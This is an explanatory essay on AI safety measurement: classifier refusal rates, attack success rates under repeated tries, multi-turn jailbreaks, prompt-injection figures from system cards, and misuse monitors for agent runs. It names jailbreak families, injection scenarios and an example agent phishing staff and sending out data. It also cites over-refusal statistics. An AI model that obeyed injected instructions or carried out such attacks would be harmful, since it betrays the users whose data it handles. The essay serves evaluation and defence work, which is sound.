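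Giving a filter more context doesn't guarantee better labels. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that context improved their classifiers, probably because comments that depend on context were rare in the training data. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a case where more context made a measurement worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of harmless news comments that contained no "you", but 51% of those that contained "you" or similar words at least four times. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but accepted the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

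This error in single messages produced a false conclusion about conversations. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. The human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance also showed Haiku the previous comment, the false rise among replies grew. Language models are likely to replace Google's Perspective API, which many earlier studies of toxic conversations relied on and which shuts down at the end of 2026. Yue and Vance did not find the same bias in the chatbot dialogues they tested.

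### Anthropic's change of unit

Anthropic trains filters called constitutional classifiers from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the original system, one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply on its own. Anthropic changed this because some harmful replies looked harmless without the prompt, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A reply of "about four hours", for instance, could refer to cooking lamb or to a poison. The new classifier labels the exchange, checking the prompt first and then reading the reply in its conversational context, in batches, as the model writes it.

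Anthropic paid outside testers to look for ways around each system. In the table below, a serious failure is a workaround that drew detailed answers to more than five of the test questions. Refusals are the share of queries in Anthropic's real traffic that each system would block.

| System | Relative computing cost | Queries refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
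| Check of the exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Exchange check in two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The change of unit roughly halved both refusals and the rate of serious failures. The drop in failures is uncertain, because testers found two in 226,000 attempts where the old rate would have given about four, and that difference could be luck. The three later systems together give stronger evidence, with eight failures in 993,000 attempts where the old rate would have given about 19. But the exchange check also used a larger model to read replies, which increased the compute it needed and may explain some of the improvement.

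Anthropic then reduced the compute needed by screening in stages. In the production version, a check that takes very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The company presents the final refusal rate of 0.05% as a large improvement on the 0.38% in its 2025 paper. Most of that drop did not come from changing the unit of analysis, since the version with separate checks in the newer comparison already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

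These refusal rates include justified refusals, so they are not false positive rates. They are also shares of queries, not of people. If refusals were spread evenly across traffic, about 39% of people who sent 1,000 queries would get at least one, but some users get more refusals than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the original filters blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related queries beyond those the model itself refused. That figure would be more informative for a chemistry student than the rate for all traffic.

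### Where a small unit is enough

Small units are quick to score. Xuan and colleagues built a streaming check that reuses calculations the chatbot has already made. It takes about 0.4 milliseconds per token, while the chatbot takes 48 milliseconds to write each one.

Filters that score a single message or reply also need less computation. In a conversation of 20 exchanges with 300 tokens each, a filter that reads every exchange once processes 6,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after each exchange processes 63,000, unless it can reuse earlier work. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) compressed each conversation into a single prompt, cutting the average length from 3,231 tokens to 173. The best compressed version still caught 93.8% of attacks in a test of harmful conversations.

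Privacy is another reason to keep the unit small. A filter that scores one exchange needs no record of the user's earlier ones, while a provider that compares requests over time has to store them and link them to a person or account. Checking every message is still a form of surveillance, but the provider can discard the text after scoring it.

The main advantage of a filter that scores single replies is that it can act before the harm occurs. If a reply would reveal a stranger's home address or give complete instructions for a weapon, the provider should stop it, even if the rest of the conversation is innocent. Reviewing the account a week later would be too late to prevent the harm. But the filter can't detect a harmful task that someone has divided into harmless requests.

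## Attack success rates: one try or hundreds

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a user who repeats the same harmful request may get nine refusals and then an answer. Anyone who tests a model's safeguards therefore has to decide how many tries to allow for each request. The published attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on that number, yet Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and that the released code often omits the calculation.

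### Goals and attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually counts the goals an attacker reaches, not the attacks that work. A goal is one harmful request from a test list, such as a request for help with a phishing website. Researchers may word the request in many ways, or collect many replies to the same wording. A judge labels each reply, but the denominator is the number of goals.

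Suppose a study collects 100 replies for each of 50 goals, and 25 of the 5,000 replies (0.5%) are harmful. The attacker has reached 50% of the goals if each harmful reply belongs to a different goal, but only 2% if they all belong to the same one.

One-shot attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals achieved on a single try. Best-of-K ASR is the share achieved at least once in K tries. Papers use such terms inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one of several attacks achieves, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. If five attacks each achieve a different two of ten goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 20%.

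They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A hospital that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would learn little about which was better, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. A study can fail this condition because its judge makes mistakes or because the requests on its list aren't really harmful.

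### One reply against 392

A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues fails the first condition. They compared their new jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an older one called GCG on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31, and they concluded that their method was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the paper had produced the two figures. For the new method, Huang and colleagues collected eight replies under each of 49 model settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge decided whether it counted as a success. For GCG, they collected one reply per goal. The new method's 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 0.31 is a single-try rate.

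If each try succeeds with probability p, K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, that chance is 1% in one try, about 60% in 90 tries and 98% in 392. A method that worked only once in a hundred tries on every goal would beat the 0.89 if researchers allowed it 392 tries.

This does not make GCG the better method, because GCG ran 500 steps of computation for each goal before it produced the version that the researchers tested, and a count of replies leaves out most of that computation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest collecting one reply each to 392 of the 500 intermediate versions, which would at least give both methods the same number of chances. The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, so it does not describe an attacker who adjusts each request after reading the last refusal, or one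 who works towards the goal over a whole conversation.

### Why an average is not enough

The formula applies to one goal at a time. Applying it to an average over many goals can give badly wrong answers, because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. In all three of these cases the one-shot ASR is 1%:

| Success probability on each try | One-shot ASR | Best-of-100 ASR | With unlimited tries |
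|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for every goal | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.02 for half the goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 1 for one goal in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the second case, 100 tries succeed on about 87% of the vulnerable goals, or 43% of all goals. More tries cannot raise that second figure above 50%. For any given average success rate per try, the best-of-K rate is highest when every goal has the same chance of success, so putting an average into the formula gives an upper limit, not an estimate.

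The three cases also call for different remedies. In the first, every request on the list will eventually get through, so the developer has to limit retries or make the model more reliable overall. In the third, retries don't matter, and the developer has one weakness to find and fix. The developer can't tell from a one-shot rate which case applies.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a real example when they repeated part of Huang and colleagues' work on two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, which included different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. On a single try, about 20% of requests succeeded under almost every setting except the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others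 that had practically never succeeded now did so occasionally. These changes cancelled out in the single-try average, while an occasional success was enough to raise the best-of-49 rate. Huang and colleagues had reported that some settings make models more vulnerable, which was mostly untrue on a single try but true for someone prepared to ask 49 times.

### Asking the plain question 50 times

If repetition alone achieves so much, some elaborate jailbreaks may score well because they are tried many times. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, counting a goal as achieved if any of roughly 50 tries worked. As a baseline, they reported how often the plain requests succeeded on a single try, which was 31% for Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in their study.

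Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to this model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a jailbreak that scores 60% in 50 tries hasn't been shown to add anything if the unaltered request scores 83%. Chouldechova and colleagues want every new method that reports a best-of-K rate to beat plain repetition with the same K.

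Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% doesn't show how easily current models can be jailbroken. It may also overstate how much harm the model would do, because many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps successfully, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies forbids. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. Several only asked whether the model could do something, so a reply such as "yes, I can help with talking points" may have counted as a jailbreak.

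### Three judges, 50 requests

Even with a good list of requests, the measured success rate depends on how the replies are labeled. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge labeled the replies. With a judge that used ChatGPT, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. A company choosing the safer of the two models would therefore have picked a different one depending on the judge.

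Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested this more systematically by running eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge was a list of refusal phrases, and any reply containing none of them counted as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3 30B, instructed to check whether a reply refused and how specific and convincing it was.

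Translation attacks, which put the request into a less common language, succeeded 96% of the time according to the phrase list, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. They ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the 50 Vicuna replies selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal, but they give the attacker no new information.

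Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the ranking of two attack methods. On Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge, a method called rewriting achieved 64% of goals and DeepInception achieved 32%. But rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had only one reply. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five replies and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

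The number of replies is not the only possible cause of the reversal. Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and each later round depends on where the search began. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once and don't claim statistical significance. Still, a paper could have presented either table as evidence that one method was far stronger than the other.

In their last experiment, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unaltered, 100 times each, at their software's default temperature. On a single try, the success rate of these requests had been zero according to all three judges. After 100 tries, it was 100% according to the phrase list, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3. One researcher also read through replies and estimated, informally and without fixed criteria, that about 42% of requests had received at least one harmful answer.

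The 100% means only that every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The 42% and 50% are more worrying because they suggest that the model's safety training had made harmful answers rare for some requests without ruling them out. A test with one try per request would have missed this. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the rise is real and how much comes from garbled replies that got past the judges.

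### How judge errors add up

A judge's rare errors add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 39.5% in 50 tries, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and 63% in 100. With 100 tries per goal, a model that never gave a harmful reply would therefore appear to fail on nearly two thirds of the goals.

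To keep false successes below 5% of goals over 100 tries, a judge's false positive rate has to be at most about 0.05%, or one error per 2,000 harmless replies. A 1% rate is too high for this, though it would look excellent in an ordinary test of a judge. Confirming a rate of 0.05% requires checking many thousands of harmless replies, and most tests of judges are much smaller.

Harmful replies that the judge misses matter less as the number of tries increases. If a model gives five harmful replies to a request and the judge has an 80% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses all five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. A best-of-K rate therefore tends to be too high, and a judge that suits a test with one try may not suit a test with 100.

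A judge's errors probably cluster, as a streaming filter's do, for example on requests that tend to produce one kind of garbled reply. Clustering would bring the share of goals falsely marked as successes below 63%, but it would also concentrate the errors on certain models or attacks, making comparisons between them less fair. A partial remedy is for people to read the reply that led the judge to mark each goal a success. In a study with 50 goals and 100 tries at each, they would start with 50 replies instead of reading all 5,000. If a reply was harmless, they would have to read the next one the judge had marked.

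### Reporting the spread

Besides the number of tries, most attack methods have settings that researchers can vary, such as the template or the number of rounds, and papers often publish results for only one or a few of them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes publishing the rate for every setting tested, along with the best rate, the mean, and "union coverage", the share of goals that at least one setting achieved. It also defines a sensitivity measure, (best − mean) ÷ best, which is zero when all settings work equally well and approaches one when one of many settings succeeds and the rest almost always fail.

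They tested one attack method with 36 settings on 100 harmful requests:

| Model | Best setting | Mean of all settings | Sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A paper that reported only the best setting would have put Llama's rate at 17%. That is about six times the rate an attacker could expect from picking a setting at random, and less than half the rate achievable by trying all 36. The mean across settings is useful for judging how dangerous the method is when used by unskilled attackers, but union coverage is more useful to a developer, who needs to know every request that some version of the attack can get through.

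The mean depends on which settings the researchers include, so adding a dozen useless ones would lower it and raise the sensitivity. Union coverage is a best-of-36 rate, so some of the rise from 17% to 43% may come from having 36 chances, not from differences between the settings. Trying the best setting 36 times would help to separate the two. Judge errors also add up over 36 tries, and a false positive rate of 1% per reply would wrongly mark about 30% of goals as successes.

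### Prompt injection in system cards

When AI companies release a major new model, they publish a system card, a report that describes how they tested it. Some cards give success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or web page. An agent that summarises an inbox might follow a hidden instruction to forward the owner's private messages.

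The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the attack success rates Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at three different numbers of tries. The third column below shows the rates the formula would predict if every test case had the same 4.7% chance of success on each try.

| Tries | Reported rate | Predicted from an equal chance | Policy question |
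|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | How many people would an attacker catch by targeting each of them once? |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | How quickly must someone notice and stop a persistent attacker? |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | Is it safe to give the agent this access at all? |

The prediction is nearly right at ten tries but far too high at 100. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some cases and hardly ever in others, much as in the example where half the goals were impossible to achieve.

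The one-try rate suits a regulator who wants to estimate losses across the public. Anthropic notes that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises it. At a one-try rate of 4.7%, the email would work on an average of 47 agents in a thousand. But identical emails tend to have similar effects on identical agents, so one email might work on nearly all of them and the next on almost none. The benchmark also used strong attacks, so the average malicious email would probably succeed less often.

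Detecting and stopping an attacker after ten tries instead of 100 would have cut the success rate from 63% to about 34%. A provider can detect repeated jailbreak attempts by counting refusals on an account. But an attacker who uses prompt injection needs no account, because the attempts arrive through the victims' agents. The provider would have to recognise that emails read by many different users came from the same source.

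The 100-try rate matters most to a company deciding whether an agent may make payments or read confidential files without a person's approval. If an attacker who makes 100 tries succeeds in 63% of cases, the company shouldn't rely on the model's resistance alone, even though a single try succeeds only 4.7% of the time.

Later system cards use different tests, so their figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. According to TechFeed, Anthropic dropped an older benchmark for tool-using agents because its models had almost reached the best possible score. The replacement, from the security company Gray Swan, grew out of public competitions such as the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.1% at one try, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at fifteen. Among other companies' models, the most resistant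 had a rate of 9.2% at fifteen tries, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published later that month, describes the model's resistance as similar to or better than that of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

Fable 5.1's 0.1% is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The drop from 63% to 1% doesn't measure progress, because it compares fifteen tries on one benchmark with 100 on another. Even figures from the same benchmark can shift when its contents change. TechFeed reported a 2.0% success rate for Opus 5 at fifteen tries, when the test had 28 scenarios. Anthropic's September card, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, lists a rate of 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the setup so that a safety filter could pass some requests to an older model, but the model under test was the same.

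Anthropic also let an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and reported both the share of attempts that worked and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The safeguards in this test were detectors that checked incoming material for hidden instructions.

| Model, with reasoning enabled | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken | Attempts that worked, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
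|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

If every scenario had given the attacker a 9.26% chance on each attempt, at least one attempt would almost certainly have succeeded against Fable 5.1 in each of the 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 resisted every attempt in nine, so the successes must have been concentrated in the others. The choice of unit also changes how the models compare. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 looks about three and a half times as vulnerable as Opus 5 by attempts, but only 15% more vulnerable by scenarios. Fable 5.1's safeguards cut successful attempts by 78% and broken scenarios by 42%. A company selling the safeguards has reason to quote the first figure, but the second is more useful to a customer with one valuable system to protect.

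These tests are harsher than most real attacks. Anthropic notes that the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, which a real attacker usually couldn't do, and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts with safeguards.

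OpenAI's published attack success rates for GPT-5.6 are averages per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a 3.77% rate for hidden instructions aimed at the Sol version, and warns that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. With that average, the share of test environments breached at least once in 100 independent attempts could be anywhere from about 4%, if a few always fail and the rest never do, to about 98%, if all are equally vulnerable. A customer whose attackers can keep trying needs the results for each environment.

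## Attacks that take a whole conversation

Tests that use whole conversations often report higher attack success rates than tests that use single prompts. Earlier messages may make the model more willing to help with a later one, which a single-prompt test would miss. Or the tester may simply have had more chances, because a model can give a harmful reply ten times in a conversation with ten exchanges (researchers usually call them turns) but only once to a single prompt.

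### The same content in one message or several

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on disguised harmful requests, sending them both as one prompt and in pieces over several messages. The multi-message version gave the model few extra chances to fail, because the actual request came only in the last message. The researchers labeled the replies by hand and found that, on average, the requests succeeded 21.0% of the time as one prompt and 24.1% over several messages.

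These averages don't show whether the same requests succeeded in both forms. If 21 of 100 requests succeed as single prompts and 24 succeed in the other form, then between 24 and 45 succeed in at least one form. A tester who used only single prompts would miss between 3 and 24 of those.

On Claude 3 Opus, half of the successful requests worked in both forms, 41.7% worked only over several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful requests worked only as a single prompt, and the rest worked in both forms. Averaging over the models hid these differences. The longer form may have worked less often on GPT-3.5 partly because the model understood only 16.7% of those requests, compared with 25.0% of the single prompts. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only requests that the model had understood, average success was 28.7% for single prompts and 36.1% over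 several turns.

The researchers ran each request only once as a single prompt and once over several turns, so some of the mismatch between the two is probably due to chance. If every successful request had a two-thirds chance of working on each run, half of those that worked at least once in two identical runs would have worked only once, which is the same amount of mismatch as on Claude 3 Opus. Chance is a weaker explanation for why most of the mismatched requests on that model worked only over several turns, but the numbers may be very small. The percentages fit as few as 12 successful requests, of which five worked only over several turns and one worked only as a single prompt. Six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

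Filters also get more chances to catch an attack in a conversation. Gibbs and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged any message in it. One filter, running on GPT-4, let through 51.8% of the single prompts and none of the multi-turn versions. But it also flagged 96.1% of harmless conversations in the same format, so it would have been useless in practice.

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that involves no attacker. The researchers gave 16 models 195 everyday tasks in which an earlier step makes a later one dangerous. For example, a user prepares raw chicken on a board and later wants to cut tomatoes on it. The first test presented each task over three or four turns, and the second put all the user's messages and images into one request. The researchers ran both tests three times.

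The share of tasks that models handled safely was on average 1.21 percentage points lower when the task came as a single request instead of a conversation. For individual models, the change ranged from a fall of 10.77 points to a rise of 6.50. The model with the largest fall had varied by only about one point between runs of the original test, so chance is unlikely to explain its fall. A task counted as unsafe if any reply gave dangerous advice. Models therefore had more chances to fail in conversations, yet they did slightly better in them. Deng and colleagues point out that the single request also removes the model's chances to step in earlier.

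### Longer conversations

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *MultiBreak* that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns increases. Their benchmark has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. *SafeMT* (2025) reports a similar rise in harmful responses in dialogues of up to eight turns.

The MultiBreak comparison favours conversations, however. Song and colleagues used a different program to write the single prompts, and the benchmark contains only conversations that had already succeeded in earlier tests. They also tried their method on 50 new goals, comparing the original single prompts with conversations of two lengths:

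| Model | Single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The conversations succeeded more often than the single prompts, but longer conversations did no better on average than shorter ones. The advantage over single prompts may not come from having multiple turns, because a model trained to write attacks produced the conversations, while the single prompts came from an existing dataset.

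Retries made a much larger difference. On DeepSeek-R1 7B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the benchmark's conversations succeeded 26.6% of the time on one try and 77.9% within ten tries. The choice of judge mattered about as much. With Llama Guard as the judge, the one-try rate on the same model was 83.3%.

### What else changes with the turns

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% for single prompts and 86% for five-turn conversations, and attributes the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt. But if all goals were equally difficult, at least one of five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed about 88% of the time. Extra attempts alone could therefore explain nearly all of the increase.

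*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reports that people attacking over multiple turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had single-digit attack success rates in automated single-turn tests. That comparison changes both the number of turns and the attacker, from software to a person. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which an attacking model had either one turn with a larger text allowance or up to three turns. Its peak success rate in training was 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three.

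A large difference can also come from a few unusual attempts. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected messages that people had written to trick a payment agent and replayed them to 14 models, using only the last message of each attempt in one replay and the full sequence in the other. Where the rules allowed payments only to approved recipients, the models made 140 forbidden payments. At least 113 came from full sequences, but 111 of the 113 came from a single group of 103 related attempts. Uchibeke concludes that using the full sequence greatly helped one family of attacks but didn't help most others.

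Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, object that studies of conversational attacks usually differ in turns, retries, strategy and judge all at once. They ran five published attacks on the same 159 goals. At first each attack kept its own settings and judge, with up to 50 exchanges per goal. Then they allowed every attack at most ten exchanges and no fresh starts. Finally, they kept the smaller budget and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On GPT-5, the success rates were:

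| Attack | Own settings and judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Ten exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and FITD falls from second to last. FITD loses few of its successes when its budget shrinks, but almost all of them when the other judges have to agree. ActorBreaker loses more than half of its successes with the smaller budget. Requiring three judges to agree probably discards some real successes, so the figures in the last column may be too low, but every attack is held to the same standard.

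Zhang and colleagues also found that rerunning one fixed strategy with randomly varied wording eventually worked about as well as preparing a set of different strategies. Their results show how much of the reported difference between conversational attacks comes from budgets and judges, but not whether a conversation works better than an equal number of single prompts, because the benchmark has no single-prompt test.

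### Fifteen conversations

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, recorded what happened at each turn. An attacking model pursued five harmful goals against each of three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2), with one conversation per goal and model. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns and ended early if the attack succeeded. Four of the 15 attacks succeeded:

| Turn | Conversations still running | Successes | Share that succeeded |
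|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| 3–10 | 11 | 0 | 0% |

A test that stopped after the first turn would have found three of the four successes. In the fourth, the model refused the request and then complied when the attacker reworded it. Fifteen conversations are enough to show that models can fail in both ways, but too few to establish how often. With four successes in 15 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 8% to 55%. Ranking the three models would be meaningless, because one failed twice and the others once each.

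The sample also does not show that later turns are safe. None of the eleven conversations that continued past the second turn led to a harmful reply, but this would happen about one time in 20 even if the true rate for such conversations were 24%. The attacker was poorly suited to long conversations because its training examples had only one turn. In earlier trials, it stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the other model for its "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges these limits and treats the results as a pilot.

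The same four successes amount to 26.7% of conversations but 3.6% of the roughly 112 replies that the judges scored. The rate per reply is so low because successful conversations ended after one or two turns, while unsuccessful ones ran to ten. If the unsuccessful conversations had continued to 30 turns without another success, the rate per reply would have fallen to about 1.2%, and the rate per conversation would not have changed. A company that reported only the rate per reply could make its model look safer by testing it with longer conversations.

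A low rate of unsafe replies can still mean a high risk over a long conversation. *TRACE* (2026) shows that the chance of at least one unsafe reply is no greater than the sum of the risks at each turn, even if the turns influence one another. With a risk of 0.1% per reply, that chance is at most 10% over 100 turns.

### When later turns are riskier

If each later turn were just another attempt at the same goal, the share of still-safe conversations that fail at each turn would stay level or fall, because conversations with the easiest goals would fail first. The ADVERSA results fit this pattern, but those of a much larger medical study don't.

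For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a seriously ill user plans to treat themselves and asks about medicines. All eight models received the same follow-up questions, regardless of their earlier answers. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave advice the user could act on, such as a drug or a dose.

| What the rate counts | Unsafe |
|---|---|
| First replies | 26.4% |
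| Second replies | 63.0% |
| Third replies | 53.1% |
| All replies | 47.5% |
| Conversations with at least one unsafe reply | 71.6% |

Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 53.7% had an unsafe second reply. That is twice the failure rate of the first turn, so repeated chances alone can't explain it. Of the conversations still without an unsafe reply, about 17% failed at the third turn.

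This doesn't prove that the earlier messages made the models more willing to answer. The follow-ups also changed the wording, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe, and Jamil and Schmitt did not test these questions on their own. A model might have answered them just as readily in a new chat. But their judge read the conversation up to each reply, so it could count an answer as unsafe even if the same answer would have been harmless to a pharmacy student. Reading the whole conversation can reveal a harm that isn't visible in a single exchange, even if the earlier messages had no effect on the model's answer.

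The unit also affected which model looked safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but it gave unsafe advice at some point in more conversations (97.2% against 80.8%).

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A fair test would give single-prompt and multi-turn attackers the same number of model replies, for example ten per goal. The multi-turn attacker would get all ten in a single conversation. The single-prompt attacker would get them in ten separate chats and could revise the prompt after each refusal, but the model would see none of the earlier messages. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to this design by giving single-prompt methods roughly as many calls to the model as its five-turn conversations. Testers could also send each follow-up message on its own, which would help separate the effect of its wording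 from the effect of the conversation before it.

The same judge should score every reply against the original goal, without knowing which form it came from. With ten replies per goal in each form, the judge would also have the same number of chances to give a false positive in both.

The results should then show success by turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) does this with a survival curve, which shows the share of conversations still safe after each turn. Each value is the product of the survival rates for all turns so far. For ADVERSA, this is 12/15 × 11/12, or 73%, after two turns, and the curve stays level from there. The method can also handle conversations that end early for other reasons, because each turn's rate includes only those still running.

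Suppose attackers using separate chats achieved 20% of their goals after one reply and 45% after ten. If attackers using whole conversations also achieved about 45%, the extra chances would be enough to explain the rise, and the developer should focus on making each reply more reliable and limiting repeated attempts. If they achieved 70%, and the follow-up messages rarely worked on their own, the earlier turns would be weakening the model's safeguards, and the developer would have to train and test the model on whole conversations.

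## Long agent runs: where in the record harm begins

When the model is an agent, even a whole conversation can be too coarse a unit. An agent may send dozens of messages and tool calls in one task, yet most safety tests give the entire run a single label, safe or unsafe. Suppose an agent emails a company's customer list to a stranger halfway through a run. A monitor is software that reads the run as it unfolds and flags suspicious steps. Under a single label, it gets full credit even if it flags the run after the email has gone. It also gets full credit for flagging the first message, when the user has only asked for a phone number, but a provider that stopped runs that early would also stop many harmless ones that begin the same way.

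*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), a University of Oxford study, still counts runs, but it gives a monitor credit for a harmful run only if the monitor's first flag comes at the right point.

### The harm window

A flag earns credit if it falls anywhere inside the "harm window", but not before or after it. The window opens at the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful act, and closes when the agent carries out the overall harmful goal, usually with a tool call. Both ends depend on the agent's messages because a user's request or a malicious email does no damage until the agent acts on it.

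One of their examples has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The user wants a company's financial data and asks for it in small steps, with unrelated harmless requests in between. At message 14 the agent drafts an email meant to trick staff into revealing their passwords. The window has not opened yet, because an unsent draft does no harm. It opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. By message 51 the agent has collected passwords and logged in as an employee. At message 67 it announces that it will send the financial data to an outside address, and the window closes at message 68, when it sends the data. A flag at message 71, when the agent reports that the job is done, comes too late.

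This 44-message window is unusually long. The median is ten messages for split tasks and two for prompt injection, because the agent acts on the injected instruction straight away.

A flag at message 25 gets the same credit as one at message 67, although it would prevent much more harm. Stopping the run at message 25 would protect both the staff and the data. By message 67, the agent has stolen the passwords and broken into an account, so stopping it would prevent only the final transfer.

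### The runs and the monitors

The benchmark has about 6,200 runs:

| Type of run | Number | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | 582 | Completes the harmful task |
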